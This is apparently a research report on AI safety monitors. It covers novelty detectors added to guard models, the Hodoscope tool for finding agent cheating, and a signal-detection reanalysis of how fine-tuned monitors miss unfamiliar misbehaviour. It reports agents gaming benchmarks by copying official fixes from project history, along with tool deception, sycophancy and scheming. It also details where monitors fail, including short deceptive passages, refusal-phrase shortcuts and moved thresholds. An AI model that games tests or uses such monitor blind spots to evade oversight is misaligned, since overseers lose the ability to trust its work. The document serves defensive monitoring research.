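The researchers choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% false alarm rate. They don't use held-out failures to choose λ, which is essential because a developer could not tune it on failures that haven't happened yet. They combine the two detectors by averaging their normalised novelty scores.

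The detectors helped most with failures that the guard model already caught some of the time. Adding both raised recall by 24 points on jailbreaks and 14 points on scheming. But the combination still caught no more than 2.2% of the tool deception and insecure code, which the guard was worst at catching. An ensemble that took the highest score from five guard models did slightly worse than a single guard because the models' outputs were so similar.

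The benefit also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. In a separate comparison, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the published average by 12 points at a 2% false alarm rate but by only about one point at 0.5%. About 11 safe conversations determine the threshold at 0.5%, so the size of the gain at that rate, and whether it really shrinks, are uncertain. The gain at 1% is better supported because it appeared with all six base models, ranging from 2.6 to 7.6 points.

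### Short anomalies in long conversations

Perplexity worked well on sycophantic replies, where the model gave much of the flattery a low probability. A deceptive tool call may contain only a few improbable tokens, which have little effect on the average over a whole conversation. For example, if the model gives every token in a 300-token conversation a probability of one in four, perplexity is 4. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of one in a thousand, perplexity rises only to 4.8. Harmless conversations could easily differ by that much.

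Scoring short stretches separately would make such a passage stand out. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this against jailbreaks that append an optimised string of characters to a request. Its windowed filter uses the highest perplexity found in any ten-token stretch. Attackers who also optimised for low perplexity could almost always get past the ordinary filter, but they got past the windowed one less reliably. Filtering also flagged about one in ten benign prompts. Windows may not help much with the playlist case, because "created successfully" is an ordinary phrase and only the earlier error shows that it is false.

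Averaged activations have a similar weakness. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an example in which familiar and unfamiliar sequences have the same mean, so a Mahalanobis detector that averages over tokens cannot tell them apart. In MOOD, averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens raised the published average only from 38.8% to 39.3%, whereas using the last token alone raised it to 44.8%. The last token is a sensible choice because the classifier head reads it and the model can draw on the whole conversation by that point. However, Feng and colleagues compared six configurations on the held-out failures themselves, and the other five each gained less than two points, so the results may somewhat overstate the last token's lead.

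### Harmless novelty

A novelty detector will also flag unusual but harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the monitor flagged 10.9% when it combined the guard model with perplexity and 98.4% when it combined it with Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis combination flagged only 1.8% of the insecure programs.

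Having a conversation in Swahili changes its form but not whether it is safe. Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found the same problem in other detectors. They relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily mistake harmless variations of familiar data for something new.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why unfamiliar inputs can go undetected. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes from each other, and these may not separate those classes from everything else. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. Similarly, a guard model trained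 to separate safe from unsafe chat could represent an insecure program much as it represents a harmless reply.

Irrelevant features can mask useful ones. Li and colleagues improved Mahalanobis detection by more than ten points on average by keeping only the most relevant directions, but they needed the unfamiliar data to identify those directions. If the 3,584 activations in the final layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B followed the fitted Gaussian, the squared distance of an ordinary conversation would be about 3,584, with a standard deviation of about 85. A departure of five standard deviations in a single direction would add only 25 to the squared distance, well within the ordinary variation.

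Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to reduce this noise without unsafe examples. They convert activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and group similar safe inputs. They then measure how far a new input lies from its nearest group, using a small subset of the features. Across six models, the better of their two versions had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.94, 0.003 to 0.076 above ordinary Mahalanobis distance. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe data scored 0.97 to 0.99. This gap measures how much labels help when they are available, but it is little evidence about failures nobody has labelled.

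Novelty detection has also given uneven results on faulty model behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy, correct cases and tested them on harder questions with names from either set. Some combinations worked well, but no detector was effective across all models and tasks. On tasks other than arithmetic, average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was always below 0.8 and often near chance. Using more names made detection worse in most cases, which suggests that with fewer names the detectors were partly recognising the name in the prompt.

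### Whether 20 examples are enough

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check anomalies and add the harmless ones to the detector's training data. When they added 20 safe Swahili conversations, the false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. The new examples increase the detector's estimate of variance in the directions where Swahili differs from English, which reduces the distance it calculates for other Swahili conversations.

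This repair takes little work when many of the unfamiliar cases are of the same kind. Out of 10,000 harmless Swahili conversations, the original detector would flag about 9,840. A reviewer who read and approved 20 of these could reduce the false alarms among the next 10,000 to about 760. That is still well above the 1% target, but it might be manageable if an alarm leads to a review and doesn't block the user.

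The repair can't prevent the first false alarms, because the developer has to see a new kind of harmless input before adding examples of it. It would also take a lot of work if there were hundreds of slightly different kinds, each needing its own examples. Swahili is the only new kind of harmless input in MOOD, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether those 20 conversations would help with another language, let alone with legal contracts or an unfamiliar tool.

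An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that such examples don't generalise very far. They trained a classifier to separate keyboards from porcupines and gave it an extra class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice. In the Swahili repair, the added examples count as familiar instead, but in both cases a few examples have to represent novelties that nobody has collected.

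Teaching the detector that Swahili is normal also carries a risk. A harmful conversation in Swahili would no longer stand out, so catching it would depend mainly on the guard model. Although the guard passed every harmless Swahili conversation, we don't know whether it could catch a harmful one, because MOOD contains none. Recall did not change after the repair, but it was measured only on other failures.

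A less sensitive novelty signal avoids much of this problem. Feng and colleagues also prompted an instruction-tuned model to estimate its certainty about a conversation's safety. Adding that estimate to the guard score raised mean recall on the held-out failures from 31.3% to 34.0%, with false alarms on only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. The gain is about a third of that from both detectors together, but this method needs no correction for Swahili.

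### Comparing groups of agents

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) also looks for unusual behaviour without labels, but a person decides whether it is misbehaviour. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was supposed to fix a bug but instead ran a command listing the project's past changes, where it found the official fix. The model described this as "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the exploit. This is a single case, but it shows that a strong prompted monitor can miss a kind of cheating that its prompt doesn't describe.

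Their tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same benchmark. It splits each transcript into individual actions, and a language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out project-specific names. An embedding model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, and the tool projects these onto a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together. For each group g and point p on the map, it computes

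Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f(p) over the other groups)

where f is the density of a group's actions at that point. A high value marks behaviour that is common in one group and rare in the others. A reviewer then reads a few actions from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

With this method, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code deleted from a project. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points. The team also rediscovered known cheating on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can't be solved honestly, and on the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Each investigation took at most ten minutes of human review.

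| Benchmark | Share of the group's actions that were clear cheating | Actions read before the first case, with Hodoscope | With random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

Flagging unfamiliar cases saves the most reading where cheating is rare. On Commit0, more than a sixth of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the history, so reading a handful at random would probably have revealed the flaw too.

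Hodoscope needs a meaningful comparison group, and its advantage shrinks if every group misbehaves equally often. A failure that occurs in only one or two transcripts may not form a visible cluster. Many of the differences it finds are harmless, such as a preference for a particular debugging method, so a person has to check them. Because of these limits, it is suited to periodic searches through large collections of transcripts. It doesn't classify individual conversations, so we can't compare it with MOOD's monitors on recall or false alarms.

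A monitor's instructions can still include what reviewers find. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the prompts of four monitors, which then judged transcripts from the same benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, and GPT-4.1's from 0.679 to 0.712. GPT-5.4-nano's barely changed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four, AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and recall at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular tricks and reason less broadly. If so, a few narrow examples can make a good monitor worse even without fine-tuning.

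## Did the monitors lose ability or only move their threshold?

After Yang and colleagues trained monitors on insecure code, the monitors missed more specification gaming but also raised fewer false alarms. The increase in misses is the largest harm reported so far. The monitors may have become worse at telling specification gaming from acceptable behaviour, or they may only have moved their threshold for flagging it. A developer can move a threshold back, but lost ability calls for new training or another model.

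A single accuracy figure can hide this difference. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models call a tool when a task requires one. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models separated the cases about equally well, but Gemma needed a lower threshold for calling the tool and Phi needed a higher one.

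### Measuring discrimination from two error rates

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

A perfect monitor has a J of 1, and one that flags transcripts at random has a J of 0, whether it flags 5% of them or 95%. J makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it depends on the threshold. The invented monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 has a J of 0.60 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.39 at 0.8, although its scores are the same. A fall in J can therefore come from a badly placed threshold alone.

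Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, tries to remove this dependence. It assumes that each transcript produces some amount of evidence and that the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence from benign transcripts follows a bell curve, and the evidence from misbehaviour follows a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher up. With H for recall and F for the false alarm rate, the two quantities of interest are

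d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ (d-prime) measures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive c means that the monitor is biased against flagging. If the assumptions hold, moving the threshold changes c but not d′, and the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

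A monitor with a d′ of 1 and its threshold at the midpoint misses 31% of the misbehaviour and flags 31% of the benign transcripts. If training raises the threshold by one standard deviation, the monitor misses 69% of the misbehaviour and flags 7% of the benign transcripts, but its d′ is still 1.

### The 8B results recalculated

The miss and false alarm rates below come from Yang and colleagues' published tables for Qwen3-8B. We calculated the last three columns for this report.

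| Test set | Trained on | Misses | False alarms | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming in code | Nothing | 0.433 | 0.466 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Gaming in code | Insecure code | 0.899 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| Gaming in code | All five subsets | 0.779 | 0.007 | 0.21 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| Gaming in code | Harmful answers | 0.443 | 0.191 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Gaming in questions | Nothing | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.40 |
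| Gaming in questions | Harmful answers | 0.351 | 0.019 | 0.63 | 2.46 | 0.85 |
| Sycophantic answers | Nothing | 0.596 | 0.049 | 0.36 | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| Sycophantic answers | Insecure code | 0.711 | 0.093 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Insecure code | Nothing | 0.148 | 0.395 | 0.46 | 1.31 | −0.39 |
| Insecure code | Sycophantic answers | 0.056 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 0.87 | −1.15 |

The untrained model was close to guessing on gaming in code, with a J of 0.10 (standard error about 0.06), so it had little ability to lose. It flagged about half of all the programs, gaming or honest. After training on insecure code, it flagged roughly one in 18, but J barely changed, at 0.09. The doubling of the miss rate, the main evidence for negative transfer, is therefore largely due to a threshold shift.

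The 4B model showed a similar result, with its d′ on gaming in code rising from 0.41 to 0.47 after the same training. Training on all five subsets raised d′ at both sizes and doubled J at 8B. If anything, the monitor that Yang and colleagues describe as failing to generalise to gaming distinguished gaming from honest work better than the model they started with.

Most of the other 8B results also look like threshold shifts. Five of the monitors were fine-tuned on a single subset, and each was tested on five test sets of another kind. In 22 of those 25 cases, one error rate rose while the other fell.

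Dong and colleagues provide independent evidence that changing a model's weights can move only its threshold. They found a direction in each model's activations that made it readier to answer Yes, and added it while the model ran. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to reproduce the altered answers. In all four models they tried, the threshold moved towards acting and discrimination did not change significantly. The shift also appeared on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored.

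Training on correct labels, by contrast, raised discrimination on the trained task and also moved the criterion. The gain in discrimination did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where the changes varied in direction and training on shuffled labels produced changes just as large. If monitors behave the same way, training one to detect insecure code should help mostly with insecure code, while any new reluctance to flag should spread to everything the monitor reads. The questions in this experiment were about household tools and physical objects, so the parallel with monitors is only suggestive.

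### Losses and gains that a threshold cannot explain

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate both rose when the 8B monitor that was trained on insecure code judged sycophantic answers. A threshold shift can't raise both, whatever the shape of the score distributions. The monitor's criterion hardly moved, while d′ fell from 1.41 to 0.77, and the drop in J is about three times its standard error. This is the clearest loss of ability in the study. The 4B monitor didn't show the same pattern, because its false-alarm rate fell.

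The miss and false-alarm rates also both rose on harmful answers for the 8B monitor that was trained on sycophantic reasoning, without traces. It had about six more misses and one or two more false alarms among 98 responses of each kind, and it also failed on sycophantic reasoning, the category it was trained on.

The monitor trained on sycophantic answers is a harder case. Its J on insecure code fell from 0.46 to 0.18, making its verdicts there much less useful. But its misses fell while its false alarms nearly doubled, as would happen with a lower threshold. Under the equal-width model, lowering the untrained monitor's threshold until it flagged 76% of secure programs would reduce J to 0.22. Only the remaining drop, from 0.22 to 0.18, would reflect a lost ability to tell insecure code from secure code. The 4B monitor had a J of 0.12 on insecure code both before and after the same training.

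Some of the gains are as clear as the losses. Training on harmful answers lowered both error rates on gaming in questions, raising J from 0.50 to 0.63. The same monitor also improved on gaming in code, where J rose from 0.10 to 0.37. It missed about as many cases as the untrained model (44.3% against 43.3%) but flagged 19% of honest programs instead of 47%. For the 4B model, J on the same test rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

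AUROC doesn't depend on where a monitor's threshold is set. A shift in threshold alone therefore can't explain the AUROC improvement that Martin and Roger measured on agent transcripts, or the fall that *RH-Detect* reports on School of Reward Hacks.

### How far the recalculation can be trusted

A true-or-false monitor gives only one point on its ROC curve, and the formula for d′ infers the rest of the curve by assuming that the two bell curves have the same width. This assumption is doubtful for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) asked three models factual questions and used the probability each model gave its answer as the evidence that the answer was correct. In all 42 conditions, this evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

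This matters because a threshold shift then changes the calculated d′. If the widths differ, a plot of z(H) against z(F) at every threshold is still a straight line, but its slope is the benign width divided by the misbehaviour width, where the simple model assumes a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. Two monitors can differ by a threshold alone if both lie on one such line, and the slope between them is

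s = [z(H₁) − z(H₂)] / [z(F₁) − z(F₂)]

For gaming in code, the line from the untrained 8B model to the one trained on insecure code has a slope of 0.64, well inside Cacioli's range, so the apparent rise in d′ from 0.25 to 1.05 may not be an improvement. A modest loss is also possible, because with a slope of 0.52 the untrained model would catch about 16% of the gaming at a 1% false alarm rate, while the trained monitor caught 10%. The apparent loss in the monitor trained on sycophantic answers is equally uncertain, because a slope of 0.55 would fully explain its results on insecure code.

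A threshold shift is less likely to explain the result for the monitor trained on everything. To account for that monitor's performance on gaming in code, the slope would have to be 0.40, which is lower than any Cacioli observed. But Cacioli's models were answering trivia questions, and monitors may have different slopes.

The d′ estimates are also uncertain because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a low false alarm rate. A rate of 0.010 on 149 honest programs means only one or two flags. If the true rate were 3%, which could plausibly produce so few flags, the d′ of the monitor trained on insecure code would be 0.60 instead of 1.05. When a published rate is exactly zero, d′ is infinite without a correction. Each monitor was also trained only once, which adds to the uncertainty.

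Yang and colleagues could settle most of this with little extra work. Qwen3 is an open-weight model, so they could record the probability of a "true" verdict for each response and compute the ROC curve. They could also reverse the question and ask whether the response is benign. A monitor that had only become biased towards answering "false" would then flag too many responses. Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to separate a reluctance to act from a preference for one answer word. In four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent caution was a preference for "No".

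### The cost of a moved threshold

A monitor in use does not report misbehaviour that scores below its threshold, whether or not a better threshold exists. The 8B monitor trained on insecure code missed about 134 of the 149 gaming programs. Its developer would have seen no sign of this in its near-perfect results on insecure code, and would have taken a low false alarm rate on other tasks as another good result.

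Whether the stricter threshold is worse overall depends on how common gaming is and what each error costs. Half of the benchmark's responses are misbehaviour, which is far more than a developer would expect in practice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 programs game their tests, and apply the published rates:

| 8B monitor | Gaming programs flagged | Honest programs flagged | Alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
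| Untrained | 57 | 4,613 | 82 |
| Trained on insecure code | 10 | 99 | 11 |
| Trained on all five subsets | 22 | 69 | 4 |

The untrained model's lower miss rate has little practical value, because a team would have to review 4,670 alarms to find 57 cases. Either trained monitor would be a better choice for a team that wants examples of gaming to study. But both would badly mislead a team that takes the absence of an alarm to mean there was no gaming, because they miss 90 and 78 of the 100 cases.

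### Resetting the threshold without examples of the new category

Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy on a task without removing the underlying ability. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers on only some of the classes they already recognised. In one case, accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from about 23% to 3%. The internal features still separated those classes, often better than before, but the classifier now gave systematically higher scores to the classes it was fine-tuned on. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the left-out classes recovered much of the lost accuracy.

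A monitor is harder to correct than Mai and colleagues' classifier, whose scores for the absent classes they could raise without changing the others. A monitor has a single suspicion score for all kinds of misbehaviour, so lowering its threshold to catch more gaming also produces more false alarms about security holes, unless the developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of task.

The threshold is simple to reset with a few labelled examples of the new category. Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples per benchmark to choose the direction and size of a correction. Balanced accuracy then fell in only one of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 12 when they pushed every model towards acting. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word worked as well as altering the activations.

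Without such examples, a developer can still control false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set thresholds by a method called conformal risk control, which needs only benign cases for this purpose. Given n benign transcripts, the developer picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (share flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. For a 1% rate, 99 transcripts are the minimum, and the threshold must then flag none of them. With 200, it may flag one. The same arithmetic explains why *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no recall at a 1% false alarm rate for test sets with fewer than 100 benign cases.

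A developer could collect honest solutions to coding tasks and reset the insecure-code monitor in this way without any examples of gaming. The developer would still not know how much gaming the monitor then catches. At a 10% false alarm rate, the trained monitor would miss 59% of the gaming and the untrained one 85% under the equal-width model. With a slope of 0.64, both would miss 73%. To guarantee anything about misses, the developer would need labelled misbehaviour from the new category, which they don't have.

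The benign transcripts also have to be representative and truly benign. If 2% of a sample labelled benign is undetected gaming with high suspicion scores, a developer who aims for a 1% false alarm rate will set the threshold above much of it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests a jailbreak detector whose threshold was set for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The rate stayed near 5% on other Dolly prompts but rose on prompts from real users, which tend to receive higher scores. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real traffic gave fewer false alarms, so sample size did not cause the rise. Thresholds transferred better between two collections of real conversations, though not exactly. For several types of attack, the detector had a high AUROC but caught few attacks at the threshold in use.

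Other calibration methods need even less data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compared three of them on nine guard models:

- Temperature scaling makes every probability more or less extreme. It can correct overconfidence, but it never changes which of two verdicts is more likely, so it can't undo a threshold shift in a true-or-false monitor.
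- Contextual calibration divides each verdict's probability by the probability the model gives that verdict for an empty input. In a two-way choice, this means flagging whatever scores higher than nothing at all. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% chance of being safe, so its threshold would drop from 50% to 9.5%.
- Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the average over a batch of unlabelled cases, so the monitor flags whatever is more suspicious than average. When nearly all traffic is benign, that could include a great many harmless transcripts.

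Liu and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, rather than misses and false alarms. Contextual calibration reduced this error for most guard models when they judged prompts, but increased it for seven of the nine when they judged responses, the task closer to monitoring. Batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's error from 7.6% to 24.9% on a test set that contains only harmful prompts. Neither method is a safe default for a monitor facing a new kind of misbehaviour.

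Changing the monitor's instructions is another easy option. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts and calculated discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) from their refusals. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, while the effects on discrimination were smaller and less consistent. Telling a monitor to flag doubtful cases might likewise lower its threshold, but it might also do nothing, because changing a fine-tuned monitor's prompt sometimes has no effect on its behaviour.

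Resetting a monitor's threshold does not improve its ability to distinguish a new kind of misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour. In one test by Cooney and colleagues, models followed instructions to conceal what they knew about a user's gender. A trained probe's AUROC was 0.68 on these lies, down from 0.91 on a more varied set, and its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. If the probe's scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would raise balanced accuracy to about 0.63, compared with 0.83 at an AUROC of 0.91.

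## What the monitors learned, and whether variety or size changes it

To train a better monitor, developers need to know what the old one learned, although they can reset a threshold without knowing why it moved. The studies suggest five explanations for poor results on unfamiliar misbehaviour, and more than one could apply to the same monitor.

| Explanation | What the monitor would have learned | What would support it |
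|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Surface features of the training cases | Training helps with cases that look similar, even if the misbehaviour differs |
| Redefinition | That "misbehaviour" means only the trained kind | A clearer prompt during training reduces the harm |
| Answer bias | How often the right answer was yes | Verdicts shift, but the ranking of transcripts doesn't change |
| Feature distortion | A rule that fits familiar cases but spoils the model's features for others | Freezing the features prevents the loss |
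| Bad labels | Mistakes in the labels, or nothing at all if the transcript doesn't contain the evidence | Better labels improve transfer |

### Shortcuts and surface similarity

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't what makes the label correct. Martin and Roger relate both overflow and sticking to shortcut learning. If monitors rely on shortcuts, their training should carry over only to cases that share the feature.

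Broadly, Hopkins and colleagues found that training a lie detector on models that denied being able to draw ASCII art (pictures made of text characters) helped it recognise models that deliberately played bad chess. Training on one form of sycophancy also helped with other forms. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie hardly ever recognised sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The researchers conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

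"Surface" is a loose word here, because a drawing request and a chess position look nothing alike. In both settings a model claims to be less able than it is, which is a narrow concept but a real one. Hopkins and colleagues also judged similarity by eye.

The clearest pair in MOOD is the two kinds of tool deception. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden-tool-use conversations to the training data of their Gemma 2 9B guard model, its recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Adding the missing-tools conversations instead raised recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 12.3%. The two sets have the same format and a similar kind of dishonesty, so either could explain the transfer. Because the added conversations were all unsafe, the guard may have partly learned to flag tool calls in general, but if it had learned only that, it would have flagged nearly all of the missing-tools conversations,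 not 28% of them.

One result in the same experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Adding jailbreaks raised the 9B guard's recall on hidden tool use to 20.8%, more than adding the other tool set did, even though an encoded request for harmful advice doesn't resemble a secret email. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar rise, but the other four base models stayed at 2.4% or below. This could be chance variation between training runs.

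Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of detector. A reward model scores answers, and another model trains on those scores. The researchers trained a classifier on the reward model's internal activations to tell good answers from ones that exploited flaws in the scoring. The classifier transferred between sycophancy (flattering the user) and length bias (padding an answer to raise its score) with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Sycophancy and length bias both occur in ordinary prose, while code gaming occurs in programs.

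### Shortcuts that researchers have identified

None of these transfer patterns shows which feature a monitor used. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) identifies one such feature in guard models. Developers often build the training data with safety-trained models, so refusal phrases appear almost only in responses labelled harmless. A guard can then learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless, whatever follows it. The researchers studied nine variants from six guard families and found a way to suppress this shortcut inside the model while largely preserving its normal performance. They developed the suppression on refusals at the start of a response, but it also worked on refusals elsewhere and on a held-out dataset.

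*When Benchmarks Lie* estimates how common shortcuts are in classifiers of malicious prompts. The researchers broke a model's activations into separate features, took the 50 with the most weight in the classifier, and checked whether each stayed useful when they left a dataset out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, they counted the 14 features that failed this test as shortcuts. Six of those 14 separated malicious from benign prompts well across the full training data, so checking only how well each feature separates the labels would have missed them.

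Most of the shortcuts came from datasets with only one label. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, anything that identifies the dataset, including its formatting, also predicts the label. The same risk applies whenever a developer adds a batch of misbehaviour with no matching benign examples. The matched pairs in AutoMonitor-Bench avoid this problem in testing, but Yang and colleagues did not require pairs in their training data.

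### A narrower meaning of "misbehaviour"

Yang and colleagues' audit prompt doesn't define "misbehaviour", so an untrained model has to supply its own meaning, which presumably includes cheating and flattery as well as security holes. During training on insecure code, every correct answer fits a much narrower meaning, in which only security holes count as misbehaviour. A monitor that adopted this meaning would pass a secure program that games its tests.

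This explanation differs from shortcut learning because the monitor would have learned exactly what the labels describe, but would wrongly look for nothing else. The 4B monitor trained on insecure code fits this explanation well, since it missed more misbehaviour and raised fewer false alarms in all five other test columns.

The training prompts in the four main studies differ in a way that also fits:

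| Monitors | Definition in the training prompt | Result on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMonitor-Bench monitors | None | Many more misses on gaming in code after training on insecure code |
| Cyber-harm monitor | Detailed criteria, written for each dataset | 75% of the gain from direct training |
| Lie detectors | Definitions of lying, in most versions | Little gain over the prompted baseline |
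| MOOD guard models | No prompt, only safe or unsafe labels | Mean recall of 31%, with no clean untrained baseline |

The monitor with the most specific prompt transferred best. But the studies also differ in their models, their measures and the distance between training and test data, so redefinition is still a hypothesis. Overflow is a reason to doubt it, because the cyber monitor inferred a broader rule from the data despite its detailed criteria.

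A fairly simple experiment could test this idea. Researchers would train the same model twice on the same insecure code, once with the general audit prompt and once with a question about security holes. They would then give both monitors a written description of specification gaming and ask them to find it. If redefinition is the main problem, the monitor trained with the security question should miss fewer cases of gaming than the other one.

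Work on probes provides some indirect support. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied the system prompt, training dataset, layer and choice of tokens used to train deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt affected performance most, and the best prompts were clearly related in meaning to the type of deception the probe detected. The wording of a training prompt can therefore change what a detector learns, at least for probes.

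### A learned habit of answering yes

A classifier also learns how common each label is. Let π be the share of training examples that show misbehaviour. For a transcript x, a well-trained monitor's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of misbehaviour divided by the probability of benign behaviour, are

log [p(x | misbehaviour) / p(x | benign)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

The first term is the evidence in the transcript and the second is the base rate. If 90% of the training examples are misbehaviour, the second term is log 9, or about 2.2, so the monitor flags a transcript unless the evidence favours benign behaviour by more than nine to one. A transcript that resembles nothing in the training data may give the monitor little evidence either way, so the verdict would depend mostly on the base rate.

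The 8B monitor trained on sycophantic answers shows this pattern. It flagged 18% of the benign responses in its own category, but on code, the material least like its training data, it flagged 76% of the secure programs and 79% of the honest programs in the gaming set. The mix of labels in the training data is unpublished, so the base rate is only a possible cause.

Answer bias is a weaker explanation for the insecure-code monitors, which became more likely to call unfamiliar responses benign. To produce that bias, their training data would have needed a large majority of secure programs, but the benchmark's code came from a collection with one secure program for each insecure one. Redefinition is a better explanation, because a monitor that looked for security holes and found none would also answer "benign".

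Answer bias can't explain any of the lie detectors' weak transfer. Hopkins and colleagues trained them on equal numbers of lies and truths and measured AUROC, which a uniform shift in scores doesn't affect.

For the same reason, a uniform shift can't explain why Martin and Roger's training on film reviews improved the detection of covert reasoning. The untrained model may have favoured 1 or 0 by different amounts on different transcripts, perhaps because of their length, and training on any yes-or-no task might have reduced that noise. Results from GPT-OSS-20B give this idea some support. When the researchers made it answer without its usual reasoning, it performed at about chance or worse before training and improved afterwards.

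### Damage to the model's features

Fine-tuning could also damage knowledge the model already had. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training image classifiers. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new final layer. Across ten tests, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on familiar images (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%).

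Their theory uses a model with two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. Training changes B only in the directions in which the training inputs vary. But v adapts to the altered features, and this affects predictions in every direction, including those where B hasn't changed.

For example, suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is always zero in the training data. Linear probing learns to double this feature, which gives the right answer on every input. Fine-tuning with the head initialised at zero changes both the head and the feature's weight on x₁. The head ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.6x₁ + x₂, so the model predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This is correct on all the training data, but the weight on x₂ is little more than 60% of what it should be.

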